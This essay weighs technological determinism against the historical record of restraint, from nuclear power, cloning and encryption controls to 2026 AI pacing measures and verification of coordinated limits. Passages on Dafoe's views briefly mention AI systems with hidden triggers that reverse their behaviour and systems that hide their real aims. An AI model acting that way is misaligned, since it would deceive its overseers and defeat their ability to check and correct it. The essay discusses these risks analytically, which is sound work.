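Chance matters in human history too. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and was right. If he and his superiors had believed the report, a nuclear war could have ended or transformed the civilisation whose inventions determinists want to predict.

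Such accidents make the long run unpredictable if their effects grow over time, so that two histories that differ by one decision drift further and further apart. If the effects fade, the histories will converge again. Determinists can point, for example, to Germany and Japan, which returned to their earlier paths of economic growth within about a decade of their devastation in the Second World War. But a large enough nuclear war might have left too little for a recovery of that kind. Determinism is therefore more plausible about which inventions a surviving civilisation will make than about whether it will survive.

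### Technologies with no substitute

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but reply that nuclear power had substitutes and that cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage. They argue that the proper test is a technology with unique and immediate benefits. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. They add that monarchs failed to contain the printing press and that British export bans did not keep industrial machinery in the country.

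The restriction is reasonable, because giving up a technology that offers little advantage shows little about whether people can give up one that offers a lot. But Drago objects that it makes the theory impossible to refute, because any technology that people give up can be reclassified as not decisive enough. Determinists could best reply by measuring advantage separately, for example by what armies or companies were willing to pay for a technology before anyone tried to restrict it. Nobody has done this systematically, and too few technologies qualify as decisive to support a law of history. Even nuclear weapons are a mixed example, since countries built them but have not used them in war since 1945.

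The premise also assumes that people will remain as bad at coordinating as they have been. Most failures of restraint happened because rivals could not trust or monitor one another. That could change, perhaps with help from AI. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours about a Google DeepMind experiment in which a language model summarised people's views on a political issue and drafted a statement they could all accept. Its drafts did better than those of human mediators. He also imagines two parties sending AI delegates to bargain in private and report only the final deal, so that neither side has to reveal its secrets.

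Agreeing on a statement in an experiment is far easier than agreeing to give up a military advantage. Dafoe himself warns against assuming that advanced AI will solve coordination as a by-product. AI systems may understand one another less well than people do, because their goals could be stranger and a hidden trigger could reverse their behaviour. Better methods of coordination would also have to exist before the race they are meant to prevent begins. Still, past failures to coordinate do not prove that coordination is impossible, and a determinist who believes that technology transforms society should expect it to transform people's ability to coordinate too.

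### Tools or replacements

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI will replace workers as well as assist them, and they compare two ways of cleaning a room to show why. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time. A robot that works without human help can be copied, so a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. Wherever human attention limits output, a system that doesn't need it will eventually be cheaper.

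Drago replies that people can steer technological progress by building a better alternative. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments subsidised it, and as production grew, manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply enough to compete. He thinks AI that assists people could develop the same way, because it has more potential customers and developers learn quickly from them. He proposes three directions: personal AI systems trained to serve one individual, cheap models that small businesses can run themselves, and very capable systems for narrow tasks such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

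A rough calculation shows the promise and the weakness of this comparison. Suppose a technology costs four times as much as its rival and gets 20% cheaper each time total production doubles. To match the rival's price, it needs a little over six doublings, or about 74 times the original production. Subsidies can pay for that growth if the rival doesn't improve in the meantime. Coal power was a mature technology and improved slowly, but AI that replaces workers is improving quickly. It also often uses the same underlying models as AI that assists workers, so money spent on one tends to improve the other.

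Drago concedes that assistance may not stay competitive at every task, and that the market for it could shrink if many people lost their incomes first. His case relied partly on how unreliable AI agents were in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. His alternative is more likely to win where people want a human involved for reasons other than cost, or where the law requires one. A hospital might keep its doctors because patients insist on them, but few warehouse customers will insist that a person pack their orders.

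Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. The Mechanize essay ends by advertising jobs for software engineers, and Drago co-founded a company that is developing personal AI.

### What "eventually" leaves open

Even if full automation is certain to arrive eventually, that doesn't determine whether it takes five years or fifty, which safeguards exist by then, or who owns the machines. Barnett and colleagues concede that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. This concession is important because most people who want to steer AI are asking for exactly that.

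Suppose that introducing a technology today carries a 10% risk of a permanent catastrophe, and that each year of preparation cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. After ten years the risk is about 3.5%, so the delay has removed almost two thirds of it even though the technology still arrives. If nobody uses the ten years to prepare, or if a less careful rival introduces the technology first, the delay achieves nothing or makes matters worse. Those are good objections to particular delays, but they depend on what people do with the time, which can vary even if the technology is inevitable.

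Determinists could respond by predicting the date as well, but such predictions have a poor record. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction in the early twentieth century and expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have done little better with curves that flatten out. Theodore Modis predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%, and in the United States it has since reached about 92%. Both men fitted a smooth curve to past data and assumed that progress would keep following it.

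Fisher and Severini separate those who call transformative AI inevitable from those who call it likely. Calling it inevitable requires certainty that machines can match human intelligence, that long-run trends will hold, and that progress will keep accelerating. They question the last condition by citing a 2020 finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years. That finding came before AI did much research itself, so it is weak evidence about the coming decades. Even without it, someone who is 90% sure of each of three independent conditions should be only about 73% sure of all three. That is a strong reason to prepare for advanced AI, but not enough to call it inevitable.

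### Whether inevitability is a reason to hurry

The founders of Mechanize argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to build it. Drago replies that people who believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to work for it. He compares the founders to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to help bring one about. Barkett quotes a similar mixture of inevitability and effort from Sam Altman, who says the road to the "Intelligence Age" needs "compute, energy, and human will".

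This is a good joke but not quite a refutation, because a person can consistently believe that something will happen and try to make it happen sooner. The problem for Mechanize is that anyone who can bring the date forward can usually also push it back. In the example of the ten teams, adding an eleventh would bring the discovery forward by about four weeks, and losing one would delay it by about five. If the speedup is worth founding a company for, the delay cannot be dismissed as futile.

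The case for hurrying therefore depends entirely on whether earlier is better. Barnett and colleagues argue that automation could produce cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people. On that view, people will die waiting if automation is delayed. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in a decade. In the example above, ten years of preparation cut the risk of catastrophe by 6.5 percentage points, which would save about 520 million of 8 billion lives in expectation. To match that, early automation would have to prevent nearly 90% of all deaths from its first day, even without counting future generations. If the risk were 1% instead of 10%, it would need to prevent only about 9%. The disagreement is about how large the risk is and how much preparation reduces it, and the history of the telephone isn't evidence about either.

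Barnett's own forecasts are another reason for caution. Drago reports that earlier in 2025 Barnett gave a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance that they would within 100. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, welfare and charity, since rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. If so, it matters very much whether those arrangements are in place before the wages disappear. A determinist who accepts this also accepts that it is worth trying to control the order of events.

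Drago also insists that incentives do not remove responsibility. A thief who takes a purse that someone else would have stolen a minute later is still to blame, even though the owner is no worse off than she would have been otherwise. The likelihood of another theft is a reason for better security, but it doesn't excuse the thief.

The most useful determinist warning is that effort can be wasted. Dafoe supports work on AI safety but points out that changing the order of inventions is hard. Someone has to identify two feasible paths, predict where each leads, and push for one that the market would not have chosen anyway. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Dafoe suggests that without them it might still have arrived about two years later, because companies needed it to make their products usable. He would put the effort into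 problems that the market will not solve in time, such as AI systems that hide their real aims. He also advises asking where a large investment will lead before making it, since money and expertise committed to one path make it harder to choose another.

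## How far people have steered technology

The founders of Mechanize, who think full automation is inevitable, concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. More ambitiously, people can try to prevent a technology permanently, or they can change its direction, as governments did when they made manufacturers replace the refrigerator chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

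People can fail to prevent a technology and still limit its spread and use. Nobody prevented the development of nuclear weapons, but most of the countries that considered building them gave up the idea, and people have limited their use since 1945 to threats and tests.

Prevention is the hardest of the four because everyone who could build the technology has to refrain permanently. If ten countries could build a weapon and each independently has a 90% chance of abstaining, the chance that all ten abstain is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Limits on use can be worthwhile even if one country in ten breaks them, unless a single violation is catastrophic. A delay only has to last until people have finished whatever they needed the time for.

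### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The social control of technology*, the British historian of science David Collingridge (1980) argued that there is no good time to try to steer a technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but its effects are unknown. By the time people know the effects, so much else depends on the technology that it is hard to change. Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control".

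American drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923, and within two years some doctors warned that the exhaust might slowly poison the public. They could not prove it, because few cars had used the fuel for long. Changing to another additive would have been fairly cheap then. By the 1970s the evidence of harm was much stronger, but refineries and engines around the world relied on lead. The United States did not completely ban it from road fuel until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

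The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as what people need to intervene. Political support is often missing early on because it is hard to win votes for a costly rule against a harm nobody has seen.

Collingridge recommended decisions that people can reverse, correct and adapt as they learn more. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He blamed the rigidity of mature technologies on entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale. His advice is less familiar than the dilemma itself. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that researchers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge without engaging deeply with his work.

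His advice can work even without better foresight. Suppose a new fuel additive has an 80% chance of being harmless, which would be worth 10 to a country, and a 20% chance of being harmful, which would be worth −50. If the country converts every refinery at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. If it instead pays 2 to keep the old equipment working, it can switch back if the additive proves harmful and limit the harm to −10. Including the payment of 2, the expected value is then 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 12 = 4.

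The advantage depends on people noticing the harm in time. If the full loss of 50 had occurred before anyone noticed, the country would have paid for the old equipment and gained nothing, for an expected result of −4. Collingridge's advice therefore fits leaded petrol much better than a system whose first serious failure could be final. The last reversible decision about such a system comes before anyone builds it or turns it on.

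### Three technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases where someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises the three cases that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied.

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Nobody has done it on a large scale, partly because scientists and campaigners have opposed even small experiments. Opponents object that it hasn't been shown to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. Until 2006, a taboo also kept most climate scientists from writing about the subject. The number of papers then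 grew more than twentyfold within two years, so the taboo had delayed research without ending interest in it.

Many countries have banned nuclear power or made it very expensive. Italy banned it, and AI Impacts reports that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut costs by a roughly constant fraction. When construction slowed after about 1970, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply, and high costs discouraged construction further. According to the table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, countries that resisted nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, because coal plants pollute the air.

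In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first for covid began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The estimated loss is between 100,000 and a million lives in the table and, more cautiously, "many thousands" in the summary. Review boards have a reason to refuse these trials, because the public would blame them for a volunteer's death but rarely blames them for deaths during a delay.

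The three cases would be impressive examples of restraint if somebody could have collected these sums. AI Impacts doubts that anybody could, and calls this the biggest reason to question its own cases. A vaccine company could not have charged the world for every life that a faster trial saved, and Pfizer and Moderna would have sold most of their doses anyway. A technology may have been worth $1 trillion to society while any one company or government stood to gain closer to $10 billion. The cases are good evidence that people can forgo large benefits to society, but weaker evidence that a company will forgo large profits.

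### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, after 277 attempts. Many governments soon banned the cloning of human babies, though the United States never passed a federal ban. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning, though 34 countries voted against it. By 2018, when Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys, the technical barriers had fallen a long way. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has produced evidence of a cloned child.

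The norm against human cloning has lasted with little enforcement partly because people gave up little by following it. Infertile couples had good alternatives, including IVF and donated eggs or sperm, and a clone would not have given any country a quick advantage. The risk of miscarriage and deformity also put off most doctors.

A single determined scientist can break a norm against using a technology. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, despite a norm against it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Most of the world learned what he had done only after the girls were born, so punishing him could deter others but could not prevent the first case.

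### American encryption controls

In the early 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Companies could fairly easily export products that used 40-bit secret keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by such a key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few supercomputers. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 3 × 10^26 times as long.

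US export controls on encryption failed because people abroad could get it without American companies. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon spread overseas. Its supporters later published the code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan back into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000, the US government dropped most of its restrictions on commercial products.

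US limits on the strength of exported encryption may have given American spies several years in which many foreign users had weak protection. But engineers were still removing support for the weak keys 15 years after the government reversed the policy. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted these keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

### The biological weapons ban

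The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them came into force in 1975. More than 180 countries have joined, and most seem to have kept to it. These weapons were probably easier to give up because nuclear powers already had a more reliable way to threaten an enemy, and because germs can infect the army that releases them.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. AI Impacts cites this research as its best example of a government doing something widely seen as unethical because it could hide the work. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, and a laboratory that breeds anthrax for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The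 Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials were suspicious but learned the programme's size only when one of its leading scientists defected in 1989.

Violations of the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals were much easier to catch. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had stopped falling as fast as they should. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and within a few years it had largely disappeared. The gas from secret factories reached monitoring stations in other countries, so inspectors did not need access to the factories to detect it.

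### What made restraint last

| | Substitutes | Could others see violations? | Who had to hold back | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Geoengineering** | Cutting emissions, though more slowly | Yes, at large scale | Every country able to act alone | So far for large-scale use; the research taboo broke in 2006 |
| **Nuclear power** | Coal and gas, later wind and solar | Yes | Each country decided for itself | For decades in some countries, never in France |
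| **Challenge trials** | Ordinary trials | Mostly, since approval requires published methods and data | A few companies and review boards | Until after the first covid vaccines |
| **Human cloning** | IVF, donors, adoption | Not reliably | Every capable laboratory | Yes, so far |
| **Exported encryption** | Foreign products | Rarely, since software is easy to copy | Every country with good programmers | No, it mostly ended in 2000 |
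| **Biological weapons** | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Hardly at all | Every state | In most countries, but not the Soviet Union |

Safer alternatives make it easier to hold back from a technology, because people give up little if they can meet the same need another way, as infertile couples could. But if buyers can get the restricted technology itself from another supplier, as foreign buyers of encryption could, restraint only moves the business elsewhere.

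Whether restraint on a technology holds seems to depend less on the number of parties than on whether one party's violation spoils the result for the rest. Italy could give up nuclear power whatever France did. But a single government that sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere would change the climate for everyone, so restraint there will last only until one government able to do it decides to go ahead.

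Being able to detect violations mattered most when there was a strong incentive to cheat. Hardly anybody checks for human clones, but the norm against cloning people has held because few people want a clone. The Soviet government wanted biological weapons badly enough to take advantage of a treaty that had no way to detect violations. However, six cases are too few to test these explanations properly, and they differ from one another in several ways at once.

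### Counting the cases nobody sees

*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, lists dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a bomb. The physicist Edward Teller planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The Soviet Union cancelled an early form of the internet. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

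Maas argues that people underestimate how common it is to hold back from developing a technology, because weapons that were built are better known than those that were not. Some cases of restraint left no records. Historians may also assume that developers abandoned a technology because it could not work, when the developers had another reason.

The point is sound, but much of the list isn't evidence of steering. Nobody chose to delay the sawmills to protect the public, and Soviet officials did not cancel their internet out of caution. Maas attributes many of the decisions to a mixture of cost, infighting and political instability, and only a few to genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. The list mainly undermines the claim that people always build what they can, and is weaker evidence that they can stop something on purpose.

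Other hidden cases make restraint look more successful than it was. A secret programme looks like compliance until a defector reveals it. Lists of successes also leave out the attempts that failed. The same list of 20 restrained technologies could come from a history with ten failures, a success rate of two in three, or from one with 200 failures, a success rate of less than one in ten. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to identify every serious attempt at restraint before they knew how it ended.

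### The same questions about AI in 2026

Narrower AI systems can replace general ones for many tasks, such as reading mammograms, but they are poorly suited to companies that want to automate most work and expect to collect much of the value themselves. Maas lists features that made it easier to abandon other technologies, including a long and uncertain path to any payoff, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. AI has these features only weakly or not at all. For example, an atomic aeroplane could earn nothing until it flew, while each generation of AI models brings in revenue that helps pay for the next.

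Violations of limits on AI development would be partly visible. A government can find a large data centre but, as AI Impacts points out, may struggle to tell whether the computers inside are training a new AI system or updating a search engine. AI Impacts also warns against judging success by the standard used for nuclear power. Two reactors are about twice as dangerous as one, so stopping half of them removes about half the danger. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, stopping half the projects would achieve far less.

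### Anthropic's delayed training run

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The delay was a small but real act of restraint, and no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment.

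Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run can use what the researchers learn before it starts.

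A six-week delay is a real setback for Anthropic and gives its security staff six more weeks before there is a new AI model to steal. But it gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare, an estimated two to three days. That estimate depends on many uncertain assumptions, though it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to change the conclusion.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more than the delayed run if it continues as AI takes over AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence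 by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays would not be longer because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

Critics wanted much more. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's position to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) corrected the second figure to 85. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

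Outsiders also have no way to check the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for something else anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. That may be true, but rivals would then have to rely on a whistleblower coming forward.

### The reported request to pause cryptography research

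The American government may have tried to restrain one line of AI research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies paused. The NSA has since pushed back on such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), and whether the agency asked for a pause remains disputed.

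In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause and argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

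Two companies found such weaknesses independently, which is good evidence for that argument, because a third could probably do the same. Restraint can still help here because a safe substitute exists, only a few companies are known to be involved, and secrecy has to last only until people have switched to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. Banks, governments and hospitals may take much longer, and more of them will be protected with each month that passes before an attacker finds the same weaknesses.

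In the 1990s, the US government wanted foreigners to use encryption that American spies could break. It now urges everyone to adopt encryption that AI can't break. Telling people to strengthen their own systems requires far less cooperation from rivals than telling them not to have a technology.

### How quickly open models follow

Any limit that covers only the leading companies will lose much of its effect once others have similar systems. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far models that anyone can download and run lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model,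 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

The lag of open-weight models varies considerably. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag by the length of task that models can complete and found it was about 4.4 months. Neither figure includes models that companies have not released, so the lag behind the most capable systems is probably longer.

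A lag of three or four months is enough time to fix some known software flaws, but not to rebuild a country's power grid. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up nearly half of a 93-day lead. Releasing a model's weights is also the clearest irreversible decision in AI, because nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. A company can still withdraw a closed model, as Collingridge would have wanted.

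If the leading AI developers slowed down, their followers might too, because those who train their models on a leading model's answers or steal its weights would have less to copy. The size of this effect is unknown, and it would shrink as the followers did more original research.

### The case for coordinated limits

If a company that slows down alone mostly loses its own position, the obvious remedy is for companies to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to slow everyone down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" when he spoke to Fortune (2026) about the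 companies' temporary slowdowns. OpenAI, for instance, paused training more than once in 2026 and decided for itself when to resume.

Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate such an agreement. If China refused and raced ahead, American companies would resume, but no faster than they had to.

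An agreement has to make cheating unattractive. In the earlier example of two companies that could race or pause, each gained 10 if both paused and 4 if both raced. Suppose that a company racing in secret would gain 12, but that if its rival noticed, both would go back to racing and gain 4. With a probability *d* of discovery, secret racing is worth:

12(1 − *d*) + 4*d* = 12 − 8*d*

This is less than 10 if *d* is above 25%, so even mediocre monitoring would be enough. If secret racing were worth 30, because the winner could dominate its rivals, the chance of discovery would have to exceed about 77%. The more decisive people expect AI to be, the better the monitoring they need, but the Soviet weapons programme went on for well over a decade before the defector revealed its size.

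Computing power is easier to monitor than germs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide up their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on research into greater capabilities. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. Companies could use the freed computers to serve customers or run safety research, so they would lose less than if they switched the computers off. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough, and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

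### The case against them

Amodei supports coordination with China on safety but considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that powerful AI has great benefits and can be built safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the competitive argument with numbers. If a company believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it leads and a 60% chance if a rival does, then by its own estimates it would make the world less safe by stopping alone. The reasoning is valid, but every company can use it, and they cannot all be the safest. It also does not count against an agreement that binds the rival too.

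Verification is a more serious difficulty. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic itself has suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI and pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under the best-known of these, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. That treaty bound two countries and covered objects that inspectors could count, yet it still collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating. An AI agreement would have to cover more developers and detect improvements in software, which can fit on a disk and is harder to observe than missiles.

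Limits can also do harm when they work. If AI Impacts is right about nuclear power, countries that restrained it lost thousands of lives a year to dirtier fuels, and those deaths continued long after engineers knew how to build safer plants. A badly designed limit on AI could delay medical treatments and protect the largest companies from new competitors. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

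Collingridge's advice applies to rules restraining technology as much as to technology itself, since both can become hard to change. Governments could write limits that cover only the largest projects and lapse after a year unless they vote to renew them, which would make a mistaken limit easy to abandon. But a rival would then know exactly how long it had to wait, so renewal would have to depend on whether the danger had fallen and whether inspectors had been able to see what the rival was doing.
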